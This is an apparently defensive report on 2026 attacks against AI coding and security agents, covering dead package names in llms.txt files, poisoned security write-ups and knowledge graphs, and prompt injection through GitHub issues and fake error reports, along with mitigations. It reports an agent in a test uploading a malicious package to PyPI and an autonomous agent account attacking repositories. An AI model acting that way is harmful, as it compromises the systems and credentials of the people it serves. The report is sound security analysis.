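The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then checked its own sites. In October it reported unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). None of the edits were on pages that general readers can see, and the foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

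## Technical documentation that agents act on

When an agent repeats a false claim in an answer, the user can question it before acting on it. But agents that write software or look for security flaws often act immediately on what they read, for example by installing a program or abandoning a line of investigation, and the user may see only the result. These agents' sources include product documentation, public reports on security flaws and databases that describe a company's code.

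### Files written for agents

Some sites use llms.txt files to influence how models describe them, but the files' more ordinary purpose is to give a model a short map of a website that it can read instead of working through every page. According to Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed the format in September 2024, with a title, a summary and a list of links with notes. A longer version, llms-full.txt, usually contains the text of the documentation itself.

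The llms.txt files on software companies' sites often include installation instructions, as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* explains. If a user asks a coding agent to add a login page to an app, the agent may, as part of that task, fetch the llms.txt file of a company that makes login software, find the name of the program it needs, and follow the instruction to install it.

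OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish such files for their own developer documentation, according to specification.website's *llms.txt*, though no AI company discloses whether its crawlers read them. The format is common among companies that offer APIs, which let one program use another company's service. In November 2026, the directory APIs.io found an llms.txt file on 7,588 of the 26,886 provider sites that responded, or 28% (*Three times as many provider sites serve llms.txt as security.txt*, 2026). About a third as many had security.txt, which tells people where to report a security problem.

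Most of these files seem to go unread. Common Crawl cites a study of 137,210 domains by the marketing company Ahrefs, which found that 97% of the llms.txt files were never requested. But that figure includes many sites with nothing to install. Of the 584,107 files that Common Crawl collected, about two-thirds came from automated templates, and 41% came from the website builder Wix alone. A coding agent has much more reason to open the llms.txt of a company whose software it is about to use than that of a hairdresser.

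### Names that anyone can claim

Most software includes packages, which are bundles of code written by other people. A registry is a public catalogue of packages, such as PyPI for the programming language Python or npm for JavaScript. A developer or agent who requests a package by name gets whatever is currently published under that name. On the large public registries, the first person to claim an unclaimed name usually gets it. Some packages run code as soon as they are installed, so installing the wrong one can be enough to compromise a computer.

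The vendor therefore controls the text of an installation instruction, but whoever owns the name controls what the agent downloads. The same is true of a web address in the instruction, because a stranger can register a domain that the vendor has let expire.

In August 2026, Alon Hertz and colleagues at Pandex, an Israeli startup, showed how often these two parties can come apart. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, reproduces the main figures. The researchers scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 llms.txt and llms-full.txt files. In 120 of the files, each on a different site, they found at least one package or domain name that nobody had registered. The affected shares are:

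120 / 8,265 files ≈ 1.5%

120 / 6,214 domains ≈ 1.9%

The second figure probably doesn't apply to large companies in general. If no site had more than two files, at least 4,133 of the 6,214 domains (about two-thirds) had one. Chen and colleagues found llms.txt on only 17% of the popular domains they checked. Pandex may therefore have chosen many of its domains because they had the file.

Tom's Hardware puts the counts at 237 dead references and 8,565 files, which would barely change the first percentage. The package names came from six registries, and the web addresses included expired domains and abandoned addresses at hosting companies. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, a reference can be dead because a company renamed or abandoned the package, an employee mistyped or miscopied its name, or a language model that helped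 write the documentation invented it.

To test whether agents act on these references, the researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages under them. Each package contacted the researchers' server when someone installed it. According to Tom's Hardware, the first contact came after four minutes. Schneier reports that one came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and that a few dozen more followed over time from other Fortune 500 companies and startups.

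The packages also recorded the chain of programs that led to each installation. These records led back to coding agents, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. The records are more important than the speed of the first report, because some computers install new packages without any agent reading documentation.

Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes an incident that Anthropic documented. During a test, Claude found a document with instructions for developers to install a Python package that did not exist. Claude created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to the real PyPI. Fifteen real systems downloaded it in the hour or so before it disappeared, including a security company's scanner that routinely installs new packages to analyse them. The incident shows that an agent can find and claim an unclaimed package name by itself, so an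 attacker may not need to do this manually.

The Pandex test's success rate is unknown because there is no count of the agents that read the files without installing anything. The published accounts also don't break down the few dozen reports by agent. The test is still stronger evidence of real exposure than Zscaler's simulated payments, because agents following a vendor's documentation ran strangers' code on real companies' computers.

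Anthropic, OpenAI and Nous Research had not responded to requests for comment when the findings came out. Better models alone would not fix the problem, because vendors published the dead names in their documentation and the registries let anyone claim them.

Someone may already have exploited the weakness. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers found one name that another person had claimed and used for malware. The researchers also describe a missing package named in the instructions of Clerk, which makes login software. OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, has listed a package with that name as malicious since 24 July 2026. The package contained no working software and reported the user's name and computer to an outside server. The entry doesn't identify the publisher, who could have been a criminal looking for victims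 or a researcher running a test. It is therefore uncertain whether this was the malware that Tom's Hardware mentions.

### Instructions written in good faith

Hertz distinguishes the problem from prompt injection in an interview that a reader quotes below Schneier's article. The instruction is a helpful one that a real company wrote for its customers, not a malicious one that someone planted. It becomes dangerous later, when a stranger can claim a name it contains.

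Suppose a vendor publishes a package in January and puts its name in llms.txt. In March the vendor republishes the package under a new name and deletes the old one, but forgets to update the file. Agents that follow the file now get a harmless error message. But if the registry frees the old name and a stranger claims it in June, agents that follow the file will install the stranger's code, even though nobody has edited the file since January.

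This makes many of the usual checks useless. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) found that 110 of 736 hosting and infrastructure companies publish an llms.txt file, and that none has a control that would detect a change to it. Such a control would help against an intruder who rewrites the file, but not against a stranger who claims a forgotten name, because the file doesn't change.

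Searching for suspicious commands doesn't help either, because a dead reference looks like any other installation instruction. Common Crawl searched its collection for phrases typical of prompt injection and read the ten cases that looked serious. Only four were genuine, and technically skilled site owners had written them as jokes, tests or ways to make a point. The same search would have missed every dead reference that Pandex found. Comparing the file with other sources could even make an agent more confident in the command, because tutorial writers may have copied it from the vendor.

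The attacker only needs to publish a package, which is C1 access in Luo and colleagues' scheme. By claiming a dead package name that an official page still mentions, the attacker gains that page's authority without being able to edit it.

### Checking who owns a package

According to TechRadar, the two main fixes are for companies to remove dead references from their documentation and for agents to stop treating documentation as instructions to execute. The first is easier, because a vendor can regularly look up every package and domain it mentions and register missing names before a stranger does. The second conflicts with the purpose of a coding agent, which often has to install packages to do its work. A more practical rule is for the agent to check each name before it installs anything.

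Checking that a package exists is not enough. A name in a vendor's documentation can be in one of three states:

| Who has claimed the name | Does the package exist? | Does it belong to the vendor? | What happens on installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | No | The installation fails |
| The vendor | Yes | Yes | The vendor's software is installed |
| A stranger | Yes | No | The stranger's code is installed |

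Checking that a package exists catches only the first case, which is harmless unless the agent tries to fix the error by finding or creating a similar package. Only an ownership check separates the second case from the third. An agent could compare the account that published the package with the account behind the vendor's other packages. A link from the package's registry page to the vendor's website proves little, since the publisher writes that page. Domains also need an ownership check, because a domain may still work but have a new owner.

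A company can apply these checks outside the model, so that they don't depend on the agent's judgement. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes Package Proxy, an open-source tool by Jacob Torrey of Thinkst Canary that intercepts requests to registries and applies a company's rules before anything is installed. A rule that refuses packages published in the past day would have blocked the package that Claude uploaded, which was online for only about an hour, but it wouldn't block a dead name that a stranger claimed months ago. A list of approved packages would stop both, but agents would have to wait whenever they needed a package that wasn't on it.

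Control of a package may also change after an agent has checked it. The same newsletter summarises a survey of registry software that found flaws that let an attacker take over an existing package or an owner's account, for example by registering the expired domain of the owner's email address. Recording the exact version that passed the check, and installing only that version, reduces this risk.

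### Security advice that an agent can't test

An agent can look up who owns a package, but much technical advice makes claims about how software behaves, and these can be harder to check. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested this with agents that look for security flaws. Such agents rely on public write-ups that explain how a flaw works and how the writer exploited it. When a flaw is new, these write-ups may appear before the software's maker has published reliable guidance.

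The researchers wrote plausible reports, each containing a false technical claim, and gave them to an agent that could search 8,651 security write-ups. The reports contained no instructions to the model. Each took about 30 to 60 minutes to write and could mislead any agent that retrieved it. The main measure was whether the agent's plan depended on a claim that appeared only in the false report. Merely mentioning the claim did not count.

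The first tests used 11 security challenges, deliberately flawed programs that people break into for practice. The researchers chose challenges from a Korean site because little competing material existed in English. In some tests they gave the false report directly to the agent. In others they placed it in a copy of the collection, removed correct write-ups where necessary, and let the agent search and use its tools.

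The researchers compared Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on nine of the challenges, testing 23 combinations of model and challenge. The models adopted the false claim in all 23. In four of the nine challenges, the claim led agents to dismiss a real flaw. In three they pursued a different and useless line of attack, and in two they recognised the right kind of flaw but tried to exploit it in the wrong way. Dismissing a real flaw would be the most dangerous outcome for a company that uses an agent to test its own systems, because the company would think they were safe.

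Agents did reject false claims when they had good evidence against them. In one of the nine challenges, an agent that searched the collection for itself found the false report but also came across code in the challenge that contradicted it, and it sided with the code. In another, the claim was about an outside component whose code was not part of the challenge, and the agent accepted it. Park and colleagues use such differences to sort claims into three levels:

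- Code-verifiable: the agent can check the claim in the code or settings in front of it. Agents almost never adopted these.
- Knowledge-verifiable: the material doesn't settle the question, but the model may know enough from training to reject the claim. The result depended on the model.
- Runtime-dependent: the claim is about how software behaves when it runs, and neither the material nor the model's knowledge settles it. Agents almost always adopted these.

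A second set of tests used false claims about 11 flaws in real software. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the claims about three famous older flaws, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging tool. It adopted the claims about seven of the eight flaws published after its training data ended. The exception was a claim about a flaw in the database Redis. An earlier model had adopted that claim, but Opus 4.6 had enough knowledge of Redis to reject it.

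The three levels are more useful for describing the results than for predicting new ones. The researchers assigned them partly on the basis of which claims the agents had adopted, so a good fit with the results is expected. For the recent flaws, they also chose claims that the agent couldn't check from the published description. The seven successes therefore show what happens when an agent has no contrary evidence, but not how often that is the case for new flaws. The Redis case is better evidence for the researchers' explanation, because the claim stayed the same and only the model's knowledge changed.

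An agent with the right tools could often check a runtime-dependent claim by finding out which version of a component is installed or by running a harmless test. The agents failed partly because the text they had been given lacked this evidence, and partly because none of them tried to get it.

On five of the challenges, Park and colleagues instructed the agent to separate claims it could verify from claims it could not. Adoption fell from 100% to zero or nearly zero in all five, as the agent marked the false claims as unverified and returned to what it could see in the source code. The tables give percentages without the number of runs, so the exact rates are uncertain. Even with this instruction, an agent that has only a false report about a new flaw can label the report as unverified but still won't know the right answer. Retrieving several sources has the same limit, since it helped only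 when the collection contained a correct write-up.

### A database that agents treat as fact

Agents may be even less likely to question a database than a write-up. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a knowledge graph, a database that stores things as nodes and the relations between them as links. In a graph of a company's software, a node may be a function (a small piece of a program), and a link may record that one function calls another. An agent can ask the graph a precise question, such as which functions handle a user's input, and get an exact answer.

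The researchers, several of them from Microsoft, worked with a company's production graph of about 42 million nodes. Agents connected to it through a shared account that could read and change the data. In five of the six scenarios, the researchers added a total of 19 false nodes, or 0.000045% of the graph, and removed them afterwards. In the sixth, they changed the details of an existing node.

The main scenario concerned SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form to steal or change data. Programs prevent it by cleaning what users type before passing it to the database. The researchers added three nodes that made the graph show a cleaning step where the real program had none. Before the change, the agent correctly replied that it could not confirm any protection. Afterwards, it reasoned soundly from the false links and concluded that the risk appeared to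 be under control.

To compare models, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a tool that returned the false data, and ran each model 30 times. One run failed for technical reasons, and in the other 269 the model accepted the false protection. The tool returned a prepared answer whatever the agent asked, so the agents did not have to search 42 million nodes. Repeating the test with a live database gave nearly the same results.

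Six of the 269 answers, all from Claude Sonnet 4.6, included reservations, and the researchers first classed them as mixed. The researchers later counted these answers as acceptances because none of the reservations was about whether the data was genuine. If the six were not counted as acceptances, the total would be 263 of 269, or 98%.

In another scenario, the graph listed a fake new version of a package and a fake successor to it. Agents accepted the false information in all 270 runs. This resembles the Pandex findings, except that the false name is in a company's internal database instead of a vendor's file. Checking who owns the package would help here too, because the graph could point to the wrong package even if the real registry is sound.

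### When agents became suspicious

The 100% figure depends on how the user asks. In the main test, the researchers asked a yes-or-no question: whether the program was protected against SQL injection. When they instead asked for a general analysis of the program's security, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models tended to hedge on the broader question instead of giving a verdict, so many answers no longer counted as acceptance, but this doesn't mean the models had detected the forgery. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues consider direct questions more typical of how people use such agents, but they don't measure how common each kind is.

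Acceptance also depended on how plausible the false entry looked. In a comparison of three models, none fully accepted an entry with an obviously suspicious name. The models accepted an entry with a reasonable name but other warning signs in 15% to 32% of runs, and one that followed the company's normal conventions in every run. Models also mostly rejected entries that presented plainly insecure code as standard practice, with acceptance rates of 0% to 20%. They recognised the code as bad practice from their training, much as Opus 4.6 did with Redis.

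GPT-5.1 rejected the false information in every run when the researchers pasted it into the user's message, but accepted it in every run when a tool returned it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o accepted it almost every time either way. A test that pastes false text into the user's message could therefore lead a developer to conclude wrongly that a model is safe to use in an agent.

The researchers warned models to verify everything that tools returned and to treat outside data as possibly compromised, but these general warnings did not change acceptance. The prompt in *Poisoned Playbooks* probably worked better because it gave the agent a specific task, sorting claims by whether it could check them, and because the agent had source code to check them against. In the main graph test, the models had no source other than the graph.

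When the models were asked to reconsider their answers and look for unreliable data, they raised concerns equally often about poisoned and clean data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in every run, GPT-5-mini in 97%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73%. When the request named the false entry and suggested that an attacker had added it, the three models caught it in 97% to 100% of runs, but a user could only make that request if they already knew which entry was false.

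Access to a second source worked much better. The researchers gave three models a tool that searched the program's real source code, where the false cleaning function did not exist. Agents still trusted the graph in only two of 28 valid runs, both with GPT-5-mini. In most of the other runs they pointed out the contradiction, and they typically recommended further investigation. The sample is small and the contradiction was unusually clear. In an earlier trial, the agent could see only that the company's work records didn't mention the new function, and it explained the gap away by saying such records are often incomplete.

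The simplest protection is to give agents' accounts read-only access to the graph. This blocks the route the researchers used, whichever model the company runs, and raises no false alarms. It doesn't stop false data from entering through the software that builds the graph or through an administrator's account. A history of changes exposed newly created nodes, but when the researchers altered an existing node, models accepted the new details in at least 97% of runs even after seeing the old ones, because programmers often change their code. Checking the graph against the source code makes the attack harder because the attacker must also plant matching code in the repository, where changes usually need review.

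## Reported compromises of code-review agents

Many software projects now use AI agents to help review proposed changes. These code-review agents read changes, whole repositories or third-party libraries and report faults or security problems. Similar agents sort incoming bug reports or try to fix the bugs. Both kinds have to read text from strangers. If an agent can also run commands or access passwords, a stranger who deceives it may be able to do the same, as well as make it give a wrong answer.

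### Strangers' text beside a project's credentials

Most of the 2026 cases took place on GitHub, a website where developers store and collaborate on code. Anyone with an account can open an issue on a public project to report a bug or request a feature, or open a pull request to propose a change to the code. GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, can respond by running a workflow, a series of steps the project set up in advance. Ordinary workflows follow fixed rules, such as running the same tests on every change. In a workflow with an AI agent, the text of the issue or pull request becomes part of the model's prompt, and the workflow then acts on the model's output (Microsoft, 2026).

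The machine that runs a workflow often holds secrets, which are credentials for other services. One secret may give access to a language model, and another may let the project publish new versions of its software. If a project's agent is meant only to label new issues but can also run commands on a machine that holds the publishing credential, someone who deceives the agent could release software in the project's name.

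In *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), the security researcher Aonan Guan points out that many GitHub workflows start automatically when someone opens an issue. An attacker may therefore not have to wait for a victim, as they would with a poisoned web page, which does nothing until a user's assistant reads it.

Several of the cases involve Claude Code Action, Anthropic's tool for running its coding agent in these workflows. More than 10,000 public workflows use it, according to Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper's *When an AI agent came knocking*. By default, it responds only to people who have permission to change the project's code. A project can open it to everyone, which is convenient for sorting strangers' bug reports but is the riskiest way to run it.

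### February: the Cline package

The earliest case was a real attack on Cline, an open-source coding assistant. On 17 February, someone without authorisation published a new version of its command-line program on npm. Cline's *Post-mortem* found that the program itself was unchanged, but that installing it also installed OpenClaw, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as a self-hosted autonomous AI agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

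LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a count of roughly 4,000 downloads. That count does not establish that 4,000 developer machines were compromised, because automated systems also download packages and one developer can download the same package several times. OpenClaw is also a legitimate program, though these users had not asked for it. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the public advisory, rates the severity as low.

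The attacker used a publishing token that a deceived agent had probably helped to expose. In December 2025, Cline had started using Claude to sort new issues. Anyone could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and it could run commands. The agent's workflow did not have permission to publish software, but it shared stored files with another workflow that did.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January. His *Clinejection* (2026) lists several more attempts to reach the company before he published his findings on 9 February. Cline then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes, but while replacing its credentials it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they held working credentials. Khan passed this on and Cline replied that it had revoked them all, but someone used the exposed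 token six days later.

The attack on the package is certain, but a deceived triage agent is only its likely starting point. Khan calls the agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. He found signs of tampering in Cline's release workflow between 31 January and 3 February, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* dates a series of test issues, from an account with a name resembling GitHub's own, to 31 January. Cline explains how someone could have got from the agent to the token but shows no record of anyone doing so. LWN's summary nevertheless treats an injected issue as the established cause.

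### February: an automated campaign that AI reviewers refused

Four days after the Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking other projects' workflows. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) lists seven target repositories and reports that the attacker ran code in at least four of them in one place, and at least six in another. Hamsen and colleagues at the monitoring company Datadog count nine repositories in the account's activity log.

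The campaign is weaker evidence about deceived agents than its reputation suggests. Most of its attacks exploited ordinary mistakes in workflows that contained no AI, such as running an outside contributor's code with the project's permissions. Such a mistake led to the worst damage, at Trivy, a widely used security scanner, where the attacker stole a token that gave control of the repository. According to Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, the theft led to the deletion of years of releases and to a suspicious file in an extension marketplace.

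The campaign targeted AI agents in two projects, but these attempts failed. In the ambient-code project, the attacker proposed replacing a file of project instructions that Claude Code reads as trusted background. The review agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised the manipulation, refused to follow the new instructions and warned the maintainers not to accept the change. A subtler second attempt had the same result. Against Anthropic's advice, the project had let any GitHub user start a workflow with permission to change code, and the workflow's log contained a warning about this setting. But the project had also limited the agent's tools to reading and commenting, so the agent could not have changed the code even if it had been deceived.

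At Datadog, a Claude-based triage agent refused to follow instructions in two issues, and it also had no access to important secrets. A conventional attack on another Datadog workflow succeeded, but the attacker could add only a harmless change on a separate branch because company-wide rules stopped automated workflows from changing the main code or approving changes to it.

Four refusals don't show that such agents are safe. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker who gets 100 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 has a 21.7% chance of at least one success. If each attempt were independent and had the same chance p, then:

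1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.217, so p ≈ 0.0024

At that rate, four attempts would all fail about 99% of the time, but one attempt on each of 10,000 workflows would succeed about 24 times. These figures are only illustrative, because repeated attempts on one target are not independent and many of those workflows don't accept text from strangers. The success rate also depends heavily on the model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts was 58.4%, or about 8% per attempt.

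### April: Comment and Control

In April, Guan, working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, published a demonstration of Comment and Control, a method that uses text on GitHub to make agents reveal credentials. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The agents could post their output back to GitHub, so the attacker needed no server of their own to collect the credentials.

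All three companies confirmed the findings and paid rewards, but their responses differed:

- Anthropic rated the problem as critical, paid $100 and blocked one of the agent's tools. It also added a warning to its documentation that the product is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests.
- Google paid $1,337 and added protective instructions to the agent's prompt.
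- GitHub paid $500 and classed the problem as a known limitation of the design.

Guan objects that Anthropic's and Google's changes leave the agents with nearly the same tools, so a reworded attack might still work. He did not test a full bypass of Anthropic's fix. The advice to review only trusted changes should work, but it removes much of the reason to have such a reviewer, since the changes that most need a security check come from people the project doesn't know.

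The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Guan told Lyons that some users had locked their workflows to a vulnerable version and might never find out that it was vulnerable.

The Copilot attack worked only if a person assigned the attacker's issue to the agent. According to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, GitHub by default does not expose secrets to pull requests from outside copies of a project, so an attack by that route depends on a riskier setting. The default would not have protected Cline, because its agent responded to issues.

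### June: flaws in Claude Code Action

Two disclosures in early June concerned Claude Code Action itself. Both were researchers' demonstrations, of different flaws, and Anthropic had already dealt with them.

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how outsiders could bypass the check that limits the action to people with permission to change the code. Anthropic fixed the check on 16 January, four days after RyotaK reported the flaw. It fixed related weaknesses in several more rounds between February and April, and version 1.0.94 contains the fixes. Anthropic rated the flaws' severity at 7.8 out of 10 and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total.

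The attack could have affected unusually many projects because Anthropic used the action in the action's own repository. An attacker who took over that repository could have changed the code that every dependent project runs. RyotaK describes this as a possibility and doesn't report that anyone did it.

Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues opened the agent to every GitHub user, a setting that Anthropic's security documentation called a significant risk. Many projects copied the example, and Cline had used a similar configuration. Sharma wrote in March that no official example used the setting, but RyotaK reproduces one that did. This matters for assigning fault, because a project that copied Anthropic's example was hardly going against its advice.

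Microsoft disclosed the other flaw on 5 June, after a laboratory test. Anthropic had kept the workflow's credentials from the tool that runs commands, but not from the tool that reads files, so a deceived agent could still obtain them. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.128 on 5 May, six days after Microsoft reported it.

Microsoft began the research after seeing attempts to inject commands into public repositories that use AI workflows from several vendors. In one repository, a copy of a large open-source documentation project, an agent followed an outsider's request and prepared a change containing malicious code. If someone had accepted the change, the code would have stolen the login sessions of visitors to the documentation site. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy for practice.

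Vendors and researchers don't always agree on what counts as a flaw. In February, the security company Tenable reported another problem in the action, and an automated reply dismissed it as a configuration issue. Anthropic reopened the report when Tenable objected, rated the problem's severity low and later medium, and fixed it in version 1.0.78. At least one flaw in the action has since received a public record, OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), dated 16 July. Such a record lets users check whether they need to update, which they could not do after Comment and Control.

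### June: false error reports

The security company Tenet demonstrated an attack that reached developers' computers through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Sentry accepts reports from outside without a login, and some developers connect a coding agent to it. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, when a developer asks the agent to fix an error that an attacker has made up, the agent runs the attacker's code with the developer's permissions.

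Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports 2,388 exposed organisations and more than 100 agents that acted on false reports. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* reports that those agents were at more than 100 companies, including a Fortune 100 technology firm. The agents belonged to real companies and ran Tenet's test code, so TechSpective's (2026) description of this as a controlled test could give the mistaken impression that Tenet had set up the agents itself.

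Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives an 85% success rate across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. That rate can't be applied directly to the 2,388 organisations. If Tenet had sent a false report to all of them, 100 successes would be about 4%, and at an 85% success rate, agents would have read the report at only about 5% of the organisations. The published accounts don't give the number of organisations Tenet tried, so the true exposure could be much higher. It depends on how many companies connect an agent to Sentry and how often developers ask it about new errors.

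Tenet notified Sentry on 3 June, and Sentry added a content filter. SC Media notes that a broader fix is difficult because the agents act on a tool's output, much as the models in *Oracle Poisoning* did.

### August: the Black Hat disclosures

By August, researchers were finding similar weaknesses in several products. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports a demonstration called Friendly Fire, in which Claude Code and Codex ran harmful code during a routine security review of a tampered library.

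At the Black Hat security conference, Elad Meged of Novee Security demonstrated attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged obtained secrets from the vendors' own repositories, where the agents ran in their default configurations. A single malicious issue could be enough to run code or steal credentials. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* says that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation at the time.

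Accounts of the vendors' responses differ slightly. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* says that all three vendors released mitigations, including several patches from Anthropic and a CVE record (CVE-2026-54316). ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* (2026) adds that the flaw in Gemini CLI received the maximum severity score of 10.0 and that Google patched it. It also says that OpenAI did not update Codex and that users have to change their workflows. Both accounts can be right if advice on workflows counts as a mitigation, but such advice protects only the projects that follow it.

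### How far one text reached

Nearly all of these attacks began with one injected text in one repository or account. Unlike a popular forum thread, an issue in a small project usually reaches only that project's agent. The effects spread to other projects only if they depend on something the attacker gains control of, or if the same attack works on them too.

| Case | Type | Known reach | Possible further reach |
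|---|---|---|---|
| Cline package | Real attack | About 4,000 downloads | Millions of users of Cline's editor extension |
| Campaign against AI reviewers | Failed attempt | None | Later agent sessions in the same project |
| Comment and Control | Demonstration | Three vendors' agents | Projects with similar workflows |
| Claude Code Action, RyotaK's findings | Demonstration | No known attack through the action's own code | Every project that uses the action |
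| False error reports | Demonstration on real companies | Agents at more than 100 companies | 2,388 exposed organisations |
| Black Hat | Demonstration | The vendors' own repositories | Projects with the same defaults |

Cline is the only case in the table where an attacker's change is known to have been downloaded thousands of times. The change spread through the package registry. At most one agent was deceived, and the people who downloaded the altered version would have received OpenClaw no matter how the attacker had obtained the token. The case shows that deceiving a single well-connected agent can affect many people, but it is not evidence that the same text can deceive many agents. The harm could have been much greater, because the same weakness exposed the credentials for Cline's editor extension, for which the company had celebrated five million installations. Cline's audit found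 no unauthorised release of the extension.

Tenet's test is the best evidence that one method can work on many agents, because the companies used the same service in the same way. But each organisation receives its own error reports, so an attacker has to send a separate one to each target. The effort grows with the number of victims, as it does for PoisonedRAG's texts, though hackerbot-claw shows that software can do the repetitive work.

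The other shared set-ups are plausibly widespread, but this is unproven. Nobody has published how many of the roughly 10,000 workflows that use Claude Code Action accept text from strangers, how many of those keep valuable secrets nearby, or how many still run an old version. The 10,000 figure is therefore an upper limit on the number of targets, and the real number is probably far lower.

A popular library could carry the same text to many agents without extra work for each target. In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a testing library for Java, used this route by adding a destructive instruction aimed at coding agents. AI Now Institute reports that Claude Code detected and stopped it but other agents did not. The institute does not say how many agents read the instruction or how many projects lost work, so the extent of the damage is unknown.

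The failed attack on ambient-code came closest to poisoning a lasting knowledge base. If a maintainer had accepted the altered instructions, every later Claude Code session in the project would have loaded them, a risk the Claude reviewer flagged. This would have affected many tasks over a long period, but only in that project.

### Limiting the harm when an agent is deceived

The breach of Datadog's workflow did little damage because the company had limited what any workflow could do. Such limits work whether the attacker exploits a programming mistake or deceives a model, and they don't depend on anyone recognising the attack.

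Microsoft recommends a simple test called the Agents Rule of Two. A workflow should never combine all three of these abilities:

1. reading untrusted material
2. reaching secrets or sensitive systems
3. changing things or communicating with the outside world

Cline's triage agent had the first and third, and its shared files gave it an indirect path to the second. An agent that sorts strangers' issues has to read them, so its developers have to restrict the other two.

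Restricting permissions means giving an agent only the tools its task requires. Guan suggests granting agents access on a need-to-know basis, as with employees, so an agent that summarises issues would not get permission to change code. Hamsen and colleagues go further and recommend specifying the exact file an agent may read. After its incident, Cline decided that any future automation of this kind would be read-only and unable to run commands.

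RyotaK points out that permission to edit issues, which seems narrow enough for an agent that labels them, also lets an attacker who controls the agent rewrite what trusted people have posted. A more powerful agent may then read the altered text. Anthropic responded by making the action ignore text edited after the workflow starts.

Keeping secrets out of an agent's reach is hard because its software needs a key to call the language model, and that key is also worth stealing. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design that aims to give agents no access to secrets by dividing a workflow into separate containers and controlling which credentials each one receives. Where a workflow does need credentials, short-lived ones help. Cline's stolen token still worked eight days after the company thought it had revoked it, and Cline now publishes to npm without long-lived tokens.

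Isolation has to cover every path between the agent and the things it could damage. At Cline, the gap was storage shared by the triage and release workflows, and in Microsoft's test it was the file-reading tool. PointGuard AI reports that Gemini CLI ran code before its sandbox, the enclosed environment meant to contain it, had started. A product advertised as sandboxed can therefore still leave the agent's surroundings exposed, so each tool needs separate testing.

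A workflow can also separate the agent's decision from the action that follows. In an example by Hamsen and colleagues, an agent reads the title of a pull request and outputs one of three categories. A later step, which contains no AI, adds the matching label and rejects any other text. Only that step holds the credential for changing labels, so a stranger who deceives the agent can at most get the wrong label on a pull request. GitHub's design passes agents' outputs through a similar intermediate stage.

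Limiting an agent's output to three words works well for labels, but agents that write code or security reviews can't be limited this way. For consequential actions such as merging code, publishing a package or using a powerful credential, a person should approve the specific action. Because approval takes time, Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review use a classifier to decide which commands can go ahead without a person, but the classifier is also a model that an attacker can try to deceive.

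Human approval is more likely to catch a problem just before the agent acts than before it starts work, provided the person sees exactly what will change, including anything the rendered page would hide. Anthropic recommends that a maintainer review outside contributions before the agent starts work on them, which stops attacks that a person can see. In the Copilot demonstration, a person had to assign the issue to the agent, but GitHub's page did not show them the malicious text.

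## Vetting sources and verifying what is retrieved

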